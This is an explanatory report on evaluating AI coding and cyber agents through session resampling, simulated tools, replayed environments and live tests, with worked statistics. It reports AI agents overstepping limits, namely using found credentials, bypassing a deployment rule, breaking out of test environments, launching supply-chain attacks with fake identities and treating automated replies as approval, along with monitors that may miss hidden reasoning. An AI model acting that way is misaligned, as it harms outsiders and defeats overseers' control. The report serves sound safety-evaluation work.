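The company can still use weights to correct for a change in the mix of work. Suppose 90% of its recorded sessions are bug fixes and 10% are library upgrades, and in resampling the new model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 fixes and 1 of 100 upgrades. The unweighted forecast is 19 incidents per 10,000 sessions. If the company expects upgrades to rise to 40% of the work, the weighted forecast is 46. It can't do this for code releases, because it has no recorded sessions of them. It would have to write such tasks itself or observe them in a live test.

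## Supplying tool responses when the agent departs from the recording

A recording contains outputs only for the tool calls that the old agent made. Suppose the old maintenance agent responded to a failed build by running the whole test suite, and the new model runs a single test instead. The recording has no output for that command, so the resampled session can't continue until something supplies one.

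If each of the new model's calls matches the recorded call with probability *p*, and the matches are independent, a recording of *n* calls stays usable to the end with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 calls and a 95% chance of a match:

$$p^n = 0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

Only about 8% of the recordings would last, and the first mismatch would come at call 20 on average. For half of them to last, each call would need about a 98.6% chance of matching. At the maintenance agent's limit of 200 calls, a 95% chance per call would leave about one usable recording in 28,500.

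Independence is only an approximation, partly because sessions differ. Suppose every call matches in half of the sessions, which are routine, and each call matches with probability 0.9 in the other half (invented numbers). The average match rate is still 95%, but about half of the 50-call recordings would match to the end instead of 8%. Calls within a session also affect each other. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared 1,085 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the first tool call contained a wrong but correctly formatted argument. The wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. An agent that departs from the recording early is therefore likely to keep departing from it.

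### How soon a new model departs

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this by switching models partway through attempts to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. One model first ran on a bug until it stopped. Gonuguntla then restored the container to its state 30% or 70% of the way through that run, gave the recorded messages to either the other model or the same one, and let it continue. The two models were small and open-weight, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and ran at temperature zero.

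When a different model took over 30% of the way through the recording, its first command differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. When the model stayed the same, the first command still differed in 35% of cases for the smaller model and 6% for the larger. The table shows how much of the remaining recording was usable, measured as the share of steps before the first difference.

| Model before and after the switch | Switch at 30% | Switch at 70% |
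|---|---|---|
| Small, then large | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| Small, then small | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Large, then small | 8.0% | 39.4% |
| Large, then large | 73.8% | 85.8% |

The chance of a match therefore varies a lot. It was lowest just after an early switch, while a model that took over late inherited mostly finished work. Gonuguntla compared the exact text of commands, so two ways of writing the same command counted as different. This exaggerates the change in behaviour, but it is the right comparison for a test that looks up stored responses by exact match.

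The rows without a change of model show that the old model won't reliably repeat its own commands. The check recommended earlier, in which the company resamples the old model on its own sessions, therefore also needs a source of new tool responses.

Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the second model's own recorded attempt at the same bug. The prediction or the real run was a success in only five cases, and the prediction was wrong in all five. There were so few because the models fixed at most 3% of the bugs on their own. More capable models might agree more often on an obvious next command, so the percentages in the table may not apply to them.

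### Reusing real responses

Evaluators have several ways to fill the gap, and they often combine them.

| Source of the response | What it preserves | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Stored response to an identical call | The exact text, including errors | The effect of anything the new model did differently beforehand |
| Cached tool server | The same response for every model tested | Changes to the service since the cache was filled |
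| Language-model simulator | The ability to answer any call | Facts and side effects |
| Restored code and files in a container | Real results of real commands | Anything that was outside the files |
| Database of past responses | A tool's usual format and error codes | The facts of the current session |
| Read-only access to real services | Real, current data | The state of the service at the time, and the agent's own changes |

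When the new model makes the same call in the same situation as the old model, the stored response is the most faithful option. It can reproduce a brief network failure from the original session, which Williams and colleagues consider important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. But the stored response can be wrong if the situation has changed. For example, if the new model edits a different line and then runs the same test command, the stored output still describes the old model's edit. The company should therefore reuse a response only if the call is identical and the files that the command reads are unchanged, which it can check with a hash.

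The company also has to make sure that its replay software substitutes stored responses for tool calls as well as model calls. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system whose replay mode did this only for model calls. In ten test replays, it never called a live model, but only two replays finished, because the tool calls went to the live environment. In a further check, the replay tried to open a real network connection to the machine named in the recording, even though the recording held a response for that call. The same fault in a replay of the maintenance agent could resend a year of old emails to the developers.

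A cached tool server makes stored responses available to many tests. StableToolBench, a 2024 benchmark, introduced one because an earlier benchmark relied on thousands of public web services, many of which changed or stopped working. Its server looks for a stored response and can fall back on a language model that imitates the service. This keeps benchmark scores comparable over time, but it is less useful to a company forecasting how an agent will behave next month, because stored responses can be out of date.

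Read-only access to real services has the opposite problem. If the maintenance agent adds a comment to a ticket and then reloads the ticket, the real tracker won't show the comment, so the test software has to insert it. The ticket may also have been closed since the original session. Reading can also do harm, because a web address can carry a password to an outside server. Williams and colleagues gave read-only access to the program that simulates the tools, not to the candidate, but a simulator that forwarded every request would still leak the password.

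### Simulated tools

Ruan and colleagues (2024) developed ToolEmu, an early system in which a language model produces the tool responses, to look for risky behaviour by agents without building every tool. Williams and colleagues build on this work on tool simulation. A *tool simulator* of this kind can answer any call, including one to a tool that doesn't exist yet. It could therefore present the maintenance agent with a failed release, which none of the company's recordings contain.

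The main weakness is that a simulator can give the right answer while losing track of what the call changed. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested seven language models on 400 calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the current state of the environment, the code of the tool and the call. It had to predict both the tool's response *o* and the list of changes Δ to the state *s*. Liu and colleagues then ran the real code and scored the two predictions separately:

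$$\mathrm{FM} = \mathbf 1[\hat o = o], \qquad \mathrm{CM} = \mathbf 1[\mathrm{Apply}(s, \hat\Delta) = s']$$

Feedback match (FM) requires the exact text of the response, and configuration match (CM) requires the exact state *s′* after the call. Every model got the state right at least 99% of the time when a call should have left it unchanged, but only 10% to 23% of the time when the call should have changed it. For calls that should have changed the state, GPT-5.4 predicted the response correctly 75.7% of the time and the state 22.7% of the time.

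In calls that should have changed at least three items, four of the models gave exactly the right response in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. The agent would then have no sign that anything was wrong. Suppose the maintenance agent closes a ticket, which in the real tracker would also unblock a second ticket and notify its owner. The simulator answers "closed" but doesn't make the other two changes. Twenty calls later, the agent finds the second ticket still blocked and overrides the block, which it would not have needed to do in the real tracker.

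Some of the failures in *EnvSimBench* were unavoidable, because the correct state included values that can't be worked out from the code, such as the time of execution. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and a simulator that can execute code should do better. But the test was easier than a real session in that it supplied the correct state before every call. In a long session, a simulator may have to infer the state from the conversation and build on its own earlier mistakes.

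An ordinary program that imitates the tool avoids many of these errors, because it stores the state and updates it by fixed rules. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared coded imitations of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 real traces, half of which recorded failed calls. Each imitation started in the same state as the real tool. On two measures of text similarity, the imitations' responses scored about three times as high as those of a baseline simulator. The baseline gave generic errors where the real server returned specific codes. This difference matters for safety tests because an agent's next action may depend on the error. For example, "Permission denied: ask the repository owner" suggests a safe next step that the agent would not get from "Error".

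A language-model simulator may still be good enough for judging whether an agent completed its task. In *Gecko* (2026), a language-model judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. But the 5.4-point drop on successful runs is far larger than the rates that matter in a forecast of serious misbehaviour, where the company may be looking for a few cases in 10,000 sessions.

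### Restoring files and hidden state

The company can avoid most simulation of the maintenance agent's file and shell tools by restoring the repository in a container and letting commands run there. It needs the code as it stood at the time, including uncommitted files. To start at call 40, it can rerun the first 39 calls to recreate their effects.

This worked well in Gonuguntla's experiment, where 99.99% of 11,702 re-executed commands gave the same return code as before. A return code usually indicates whether a command succeeded, so the check would miss a command that succeeded both times but produced different output. Rebuilding state from a list of edits is harder. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes editing tools that accept small differences in spacing between the text an agent quotes and the text in the file. A replay program that requires an exact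 match skips some edits that the real tool made, so the researchers added the same tolerance to their program.

A correct set of files can still leave out part of the state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined this in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps in which agents write code to send messages, manage playlists or make payments. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 by an agent based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and reran the archived code unchanged in fresh copies of AppWorld. No model was involved, so any difference from the original runs had to come from the reconstruction.

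They replayed each of the 71 runs twice under each of two policies for random numbers, for a total of 284 replays. One policy set the random seed once at the start, and the other also reset the generator to that seed before every step. They accepted a run only if both replays reproduced all the printed output, all 12 files of database changes, and the grader's verdict with its test counts. They accepted 42 runs with a single seed and 68 with repeated resets. Most of that gap disappeared when they required less to match.

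| What had to match | Seed set once | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run never finished within the computing limits, so its final state is unknown under both policies. All 41 runs with at most one login passed under both policies. Of the 30 runs with more logins, one passed with a single seed and 27 passed with resets. Each login in AppWorld creates an access token with a random expiry time, and in 25 of the 29 runs that failed with a single seed, the replay first went wrong where the printed text depended on that time. When Liu and Lu let these 25 runs continue, 24 ended with the right database changes and verdict.

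Rejecting those 24 runs would be too strict if only the final database matters, but it may be justified for resampling, because a new model would read the changed text and could act on it.

Four other runs had the right output and verdict but the wrong database contents. Liu and Lu compared the rows to rule out a difference only in record order, and found that the phone app's users, text messages and password-reset codes differed. The grader may still have been right, because it checks whether the task is complete, not whether every field matches the original run.

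Hidden state caused subtler problems. Liu and Lu chose a 65-step run with 20 logins that had passed every check under both policies and ended with identical database rows. They then made an extra call in both reconstructions to request a password-reset code. Both returned the same successful response but stored different codes, because their random-number generators had reached different positions. Setting the generators to the same position before the call removed the difference. Either code would have been valid, so this difference alone would not change whether an agent succeeded.

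A second experiment on the same run had a more serious result. With resets, all 20 logins had produced the same access token, as in the original log, while with a single seed they had produced 20 different ones. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token, then used the first token to read data and add a playlist. In the single-seed reconstruction, the first token still worked and the program created the playlist. In the reconstruction with resets, the logout had cancelled the only token, so the app refused both requests. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, outside the database, so comparing database files would not have revealed the problem. Both reconstructions refused the requests when Liu and Lu forced them to use the same token throughout, and both accepted the requests when the tokens were forced to differ. An infrastructure fault left only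 one of the two planned repetitions of the comparison with differing tokens.

Grading can also interfere with a replay. AppWorld's grader redirects part of the software to a different copy of the database, so exporting the results after grading can save the wrong data. Exporting at that point would have cut the accepted runs from 42 to 35 with a single seed, and from 68 to 58 with resets. Liu and Lu fixed the export for all ten affected runs by keeping a reference to the original data before grading. Saving a copy of the database before grading would also prevent the error.

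The study covers one old version of AppWorld and one agent, and both hidden-state experiments use a single run chosen because it was informative. A small check on 12 cases from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, found no discrepancies, but most of the calls were simple file operations. The results show that a replay can pass reasonable checks and still respond differently to the next call, though they are too narrow to establish how common these problems are. For the maintenance agent, the state to save would include login sessions, running processes, the clock and the random-number generator, as well as the repository.

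### OpenAI's simulated Codex sessions

Williams and colleagues combined several of these methods to simulate coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They randomly sampled about 120,000 Codex sessions for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had carried out the original sessions. GPT-5.5 generated a new final turn for each, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

The simulator could read the original session, so it could repeat the recorded response to an identical call and adapt a recorded response for a similar call. It could also run commands in a container with the matching version of the code, search a database of calls and responses from other sessions, and access network services in read-only mode.

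To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 another prompt to act as a judge. The judge received the shared opening of a session and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that could not tell the versions apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. Each aid they tested appeared to help on its own, and the benefits added up.

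The 11.6% is a useful control because it shows that the judge could recognise poor simulations. The 49.5% shows that the aids removed most of the clues this judge relied on, but not that the tool responses were correct. The judge compared the text of two sessions, and *EnvSimBench* found that a simulator can produce a perfect response even when its underlying state is wrong. Language-model judges can also miss large effects. When Gurram asked a group of them to estimate the damage done by the wrong first argument, they estimated 2.5 percentage points, but the actual figure was 22.

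An average near 50% can also hide a small number of bad simulations. Suppose the judge always recognised 1% of the simulated sessions as fake and could only guess at the rest. It would pick the simulated version in 0.99 × 50% = 49.5% of cases, exactly the published figure. If that 1%, or 1,200 of the 120,000 sessions, were the sessions in which the agent met a refusal or found a password, the simulation could look almost perfect and still be useless for forecasting serious misbehaviour.

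The simulator may also have become good at deceiving this particular judge. Williams and colleagues improved the prompts for both over eight rounds, alternating between a more convincing simulator and a stricter judge. This is better than improving the simulator alone, but the simulator and judge used the same model and may share its blind spots. A different model, or a software engineer who knows the repository, might notice other clues. A judge can also pick correctly for reasons unrelated to the tools, since the real turns came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5.

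Evaluators can test a forecast more directly by checking whether the simulation reproduces a rate they already know. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own sessions with simulated tools, and the rates in each category of misalignment were similar to those in real internal use. This supports the forecasts for behaviour that is common enough to measure. If the company with the maintenance agent also uses a realism judge, it should run the judge separately on sessions with permission errors, because those sessions contribute little to an overall average.

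### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI improved the method and used it again before releasing Astra. It had addressed the sampling-pipeline mismatch that Williams and colleagues suspected in their ChatGPT forecasts. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in the production Codex harness, each with its own system prompt. It selected 54,218 internal tasks that had used at least one tool and whose conversation and files it could restore. Each model generated a new final turn for every task, while a language-model simulator that could run code in the restored workspace supplied the tool responses.

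OpenAI then had an automated monitor rate the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 means behaviour that appears to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

| Flag from the monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
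|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Severity 3 or above | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 | None | None |

Astra had 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above. If the flags are independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, and the data are compatible with a true reduction of between about 30% and 70%. That range covers only sampling error, not errors by the monitor and the simulator, which could be larger.

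The monitor judged misalignment from the model's private reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so part of the reduction could reflect behaviour that the monitor missed. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often than Sol's, but the reduction was similar (about 57%) in tasks where neither model mentioned it.

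The simulated sessions were somewhat easier to recognise than in the earlier study. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol picked Astra's simulated turn as the real one 42.6% of the time, down from 49.5%. A judge that always recognised about 15% of the simulations and guessed at the rest would produce the same rate. OpenAI had also changed the judge, the tested model and the set of tasks, so the decline does not show that the simulator got worse.

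OpenAI's published examples show how much a flag can depend on the simulator. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the settings of a running service, found its secret token, and used the token to read Slack messages as that service. This could happen in the simulation only because one tool response contained a token and a later response accepted it. If the settings had been unreadable, the same model might have stopped and asked for help. In another example, Astra encountered a rule that allowed deployment only from the main branch, and changed the deployment script to make an exception. The script was a file, which the restored workspace could reproduce much more reliably than a login to Slack.

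Both models ran with the same kind of simulator, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than either model's rate. But an error in the simulator cancels out only if it affects both models equally. If the simulator produced working passwords too readily, it would add more flags for whichever model searched for passwords more often.

Astra was flagged more often for credential searching, even though flags fell overall, including those for deception and exfiltration. OpenAI treats the simulation as an extra signal about the risks of using Astra internally, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose work differs from that of OpenAI's employees. It also notes that Astra still sometimes uses privileged access without clear approval.

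For the maintenance company, the increase in credential searches could matter more than the fall in the total, because its agent has a shell that can read settings files and an email tool that can send what it finds. In a simulated test, the company decides whether a search of those files turns up no password, a fake one that the tracker accepts, or a fake one that it rejects, and each choice would lead to a different rate of incidents. To choose realistically, the company first has to find out what the agent's account can read and which systems would accept the credentials it found.

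## Running the agent on live systems

If the maintenance agent tries a password it finds during a live test, a working login system accepts or rejects it, so the company doesn't have to invent the response. How much else is real depends on where the agent runs. An *isolated copy* is a set of working systems that evaluators build for the test and cut off from everything outside. A *staging system* is a company's rehearsal version of its own set-up, here connected to real outside services through test accounts. On the open internet, the agent can also reach websites and people unrelated to the test.

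| | Isolated copy | Staging system with real connectors | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent makes | Real inside the copy, and a reset removes them | Real in the test accounts, though the service may keep a history | Real, and often permanent |
| Delays and failures | Only those of the copy's own machines | The service's actual rate limits, slow replies and outages | All of these, plus websites that block automated visitors |
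| Other people | None, or scripted ones | Colleagues who know about the test, or scripted ones | Strangers who never agreed to take part |
| What stays artificial | The data, the traffic and the lack of anyone watching | The amount and age of the data, and the low stakes | The assigned task, and any safeguards that evaluators switched off |

For the maintenance agent, an isolated copy would contain the repository, a local issue tracker and a mail server that stores messages instead of delivering them. Editing the permission file would really change the agent's permissions, and a slow test suite would use up its two hours. But its emails would go unanswered unless the company wrote a script to reply. In staging, the agent would use the real tracker in a separate workspace, where a login can expire mid-session. The workspace would still lack years of half-finished tickets unless the company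 copied them in.

Even a carefully built copy leaves a lot out. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It represents a fictional research company whose internal traffic is encrypted or signed and whose machines have automated protection. AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

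The logins and privileges in Zero Energy worked as they would in a real company, but no security team was watching. A real team would have had time to notice the attacks, since the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. The network also had no real users and no cloud login service, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly inside nested virtual machines. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can attack an unwatched network of this kind, but weak evidence about a watched one. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

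A copy can also differ from the original by accident. When OpenAI asked Astra to attack a widely used browser, the model produced a working attack after 29 hours. Experts then found that the test build lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. Without the second test, OpenAI would still have been right that Astra could attack the browser, but would have underestimated how long the attack took.

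### How live results differ from offline ones

The longest-running comparisons of live and offline tests involve agents that use websites. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, stored web pages with the actions people had taken on them and scored an agent on whether it chose the same next action. An agent lost points for using the search box where the person had used a menu, even if both routes led to the right page. In 2024, the developers of an agent called SeeAct also ran it on live websites and found that offline scoring understated its success for this reason.

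*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) reports an error in the other direction. Its benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The agent Browser Use completed about 30% of the tasks, although its developers had reported about 89% on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61%. Most of the others did no better than SeeAct, which was already a year old.

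WebVoyager also used live websites, so this was not a comparison between offline and live testing. The gap came largely from the choice of tasks. A simple agent that relied on Google searches could complete about half of WebVoyager's tasks, so high scores there did not require much skill at using websites. A company that connects its agent to a real tracker but assigns it only easy tickets would have the same problem.

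Live services also make grading harder, because the right answer can change. *MCP-Universe*, a 2025 benchmark from Salesforce, has 231 tasks that use real tool servers. Some require information such as current prices, so the grader looks up the answer when it scores the run. If it used a stored answer, it would eventually mark correct responses as wrong.

Agents on the live internet can also look up solutions, as they did in the runs that Cursor audited. OpenAI tested Astra on an offline version of ExploitGym, a set of 869 software-attack challenges, and didn't let the agent install packages during a run. OpenAI chose these restrictions partly to reduce cheating and partly to make it harder for the agent to break out. Real attackers would have internet access and could install packages, so the offline version measures the model's own skill better than it measures what an attacker could do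 with the model.

Live conditions can raise or lower a score. Korea's partly live tools may have contributed to the changed ranking in its joint test with Singapore.

### Scores that change from day to day

A live score also depends on when evaluators run the test. The system may be slow that day, or its owner may have moved a button. Such changes affect many tasks at once, so they don't average out as independent errors would.

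Suppose the company runs 100 tasks in staging (all the numbers in this example are invented). Some tasks are harder than others, which gives a variance of 0.15 between tasks. The agent also sometimes fails a task that it completes on another attempt, which gives an average variance of 0.08 within tasks. These add up to 0.23, the total variance for an agent that succeeds about 64% of the time. Finally, the conditions on a given day shift the whole score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, or a variance of 0.03² = 0.0009. With *n* tasks, *K* runs of each task and *D* days, with the runs spread evenly over the days, the variance of the average score is:

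$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{0.15}{n} + \frac{0.08}{nK} + \frac{0.0009}{D}$$

| Plan | Between tasks | Within tasks | Day | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each, one day | 0.00150 | 0.00080 | 0.00090 | 5.7 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each, one day | 0.00150 | 0.00016 | 0.00090 | 5.1 points |
| 400 tasks, one run each, one day | 0.00038 | 0.00020 | 0.00090 | 3.8 points |
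| 100 tasks, five runs each, five days | 0.00150 | 0.00016 | 0.00018 | 4.3 points |

Running every task five times on the same day takes five times as many runs but lowers the standard error only from 5.7 to 5.1 points, because repetition shrinks only the variance within tasks. Even unlimited repetition would leave it at 4.9. Adding tasks helps more, since it shrinks the variance both between and within tasks. But the standard error can't fall below the 3 points due to the day itself, however many tasks the company runs that day. Spreading the 500 runs over five days lowers the standard error to 4.3 points without adding runs.

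Evaluators can easily overlook the day effect because results from a single day contain no information about it. If the company calculated the standard error for 400 tasks in the usual way, from the variation between results, it would get 2.4 points instead of 3.8. It would then be too confident that the score would hold the following week.

To compare its old and new models, the company should run both on the same tasks on the same day. Suppose their chances of success on each task have a correlation of 0.8, because both models find similar tasks hard. With 100 tasks and one run per model, the difference between their scores has this variance:

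$$\frac{2 \times 0.15 \times (1-0.8)}{100} + \frac{2 \times 0.08}{100} = 0.0022$$

The standard error is about 4.7 points. If the company tested the models on different days, the effects of the two days would add 2 × 0.0009 to the variance, raising the standard error to 6.3 points. If it also used different tasks for each model, the standard error would be 8 points.

Pairing removes the day effect only if the day affects both models equally. A slow tracker will harm a model that makes many calls more than one that makes few, and conditions can change between morning and afternoon. The company should interleave the two models' runs in random order and give each model its own workspace so they don't edit each other's tickets.

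The company also has to reset each workspace between runs. In an isolated copy, it can restore a saved image of the machines. In staging, it has to close tickets, delete branches and cancel login tokens, then check that the workspace is in the same state as at the start of the last run. Some traces may remain. For example, the tracker may count requests from earlier runs towards a daily limit and refuse requests from a later run.

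Logs help the company explain differences that pairing and resets don't remove. The harness should save every tool response with its time and error code. Several times a day, the company could also run a short script that uses no AI and performs a few fixed actions, such as opening a ticket and sending an email. If the script starts to fail when the agent's score falls, the service is probably at fault. The company can also reuse the logged responses in later recorded tests, but it will need to protect any passwords and personal data in them.

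Before the test, the company should decide how to count runs that a fault interrupts. An infrastructure problem ended one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 attempts on Zero Energy, so it succeeded in 100% of completed runs but 92% of all attempts. Excluding the interrupted run makes sense if the fault was unrelated to the agent, but would be misleading if the agent had overloaded the server.

### Tests that reached outsiders

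Live tests can also do damage. In 2026, agents in several cybersecurity evaluations took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

| Evaluation | When | How the agents reached outside systems | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal cyber evaluation | 11–13 July | They broke out of the test environment | About 700 of 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face |
| AISI's practice networks | 25–28 July | AISI had deliberately allowed internet access | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
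| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | OpenAI learned of it on 29 July | A configuration error connected the test to the internet | A break-in at one real website |
| Tests of Claude built by an outside partner | From April | A configuration error connected the tests to the internet | Four incidents, each with one agent |

The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, was the only one of these cases in which agents broke out of a test environment. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), where METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

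According to OpenAI's (2026) statement on outside cyber evaluations, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, told the models it was testing that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. They therefore needed no elaborate escape to get online. The fictional company they were supposed to attack happened to have the same name as a real website's domain, and one model broke into that website, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. Irregular has found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published the statement.

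The Claude incidents had a similar cause. Anthropic reports that all four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, which told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* adds that none of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and that the sessions involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

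These cases clearly show that the containment failed, but it is harder to tell from them how the models would behave in use. If evaluators tell an agent in the prompt that everything it can reach is simulated, it may reasonably treat a real website as a permitted target. A user of the maintenance agent would not normally give it that impression. The evaluators could have avoided the ambiguity by stating which systems were in scope and checking the connection before the run.

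It also took Anthropic several months to find all four incidents. Its first search covered 141,006 runs but skipped some transcripts, and the fourth incident came to light in August while staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the number of serious cases, but Claude could have misjudged harmful actions as harmless, and a search long after the event can't prevent damage.

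More cases became public in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists testing incidents from that year, including a break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, where an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files.

### AISI's live runs and simulated runs

AISI's incident is especially informative because AISI later simulated similar conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two practice networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack but gave no rules for using the internet.

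Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, planting malicious code in software that the target may later install. It used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

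These percentages are less precise than ordinary sampling errors would suggest, because the runs affected one another. AISI could rebuild its practice networks between runs, but it could not reset the public internet. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Sol's unsanctioned actions included using a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Without that agent, Sol might have taken no unsanctioned actions.

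The set-up also contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not complete the task within the permitted scope. An agent may be more likely to break rules when its task seems impossible. However, some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour.

Before Astra's release, AISI tested similar behaviour without touching real systems by having language models simulate the tool responses. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports the results from OpenAI's system card. Supply-chain attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly prohibited it.

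| Test | Instructions on internet use | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet, July | None | Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
| Live internet, July | None | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsanctioned actions in 1 of 35 runs |
| Simulated tools, in the system card | None | GPT-6 Astra | Supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs |
| Simulated tools, in the system card | Use prohibited | GPT-6 Astra | Supply-chain attacks in 2 of 500 runs |

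The simulated test can't confirm the July rates, because it used a different model and counted a narrower kind of behaviour. But simulation let AISI compare different instructions over about a thousand runs, which nobody could responsibly do with real software maintainers. AISI repeated the task about 500 times under each version of the instructions and found a 30-fold difference in the attack rate. This suggests that clear instructions prevent most of these attacks but not all. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate with the prohibition in place could be as high as about 1.4%.

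In a later report, published on 28 September, AISI found that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security doesn't explain why Astra's rate is more than twice the 12.0% in the system card. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If AISI ran each model equally often, it needed at least 48 runs per model to get both 29.2% and 6.3%. Even with only 48 runs, a gap this large from 12.0% would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests.

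The later test may have used a different set-up from the runs in the system card. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* mentions that Astra proposed an unauthorised attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. If the system card runs included no such summary, the later test measured what Astra does once the permitted routes seem to have failed. Astra would probably attack more often in that situation than from a fresh start, but this is only a possible explanation.

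The simulated user may also have raised the later rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have refused permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the reply could not have affected them in the same way.

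The rate of completed attacks also depends on how the simulated victims behave. In July, a real maintainer refused the malicious code, but in the simulation that Punto Informatico describes, the reviewer was deceived and approved it. If simulated reviewers are easier to fool than real ones, the 29.2% figure overstates how many attacks would succeed, though it could still be a good measure of how often Astra attempts them. For its own agent, the company should count attempts and completed actions separately.

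### What isolation removes, and the controls since July

Evaluators who isolate a test to protect outsiders also remove some of the conditions they want to study. AISI did all its Zero Energy runs without internet access, and both Astra models still succeeded. If they had failed, it might have been because they could not download a tool. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting common tools and a copy of a software library inside the isolated network.

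Isolation is a bigger obstacle when evaluators want to know what an agent will choose to do. They can't test whether an agent would deceive strangers if it has no access to any. A simulated internet gives it the opportunity, but the agent may notice that the people and websites are not real. AISI considers this the main limitation of its Astra results. Even an isolated environment may contain unintended clues about the outside world. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

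Human supervision can make it safer to let an agent keep some of its access during a test. In its browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, while experts supervised the runs for safety without guiding the research. This preserves more of the conditions an attacker would have, but supervising tests that last 12 to 41 hours is expensive, and a handful of runs is too few to measure rare behaviour.

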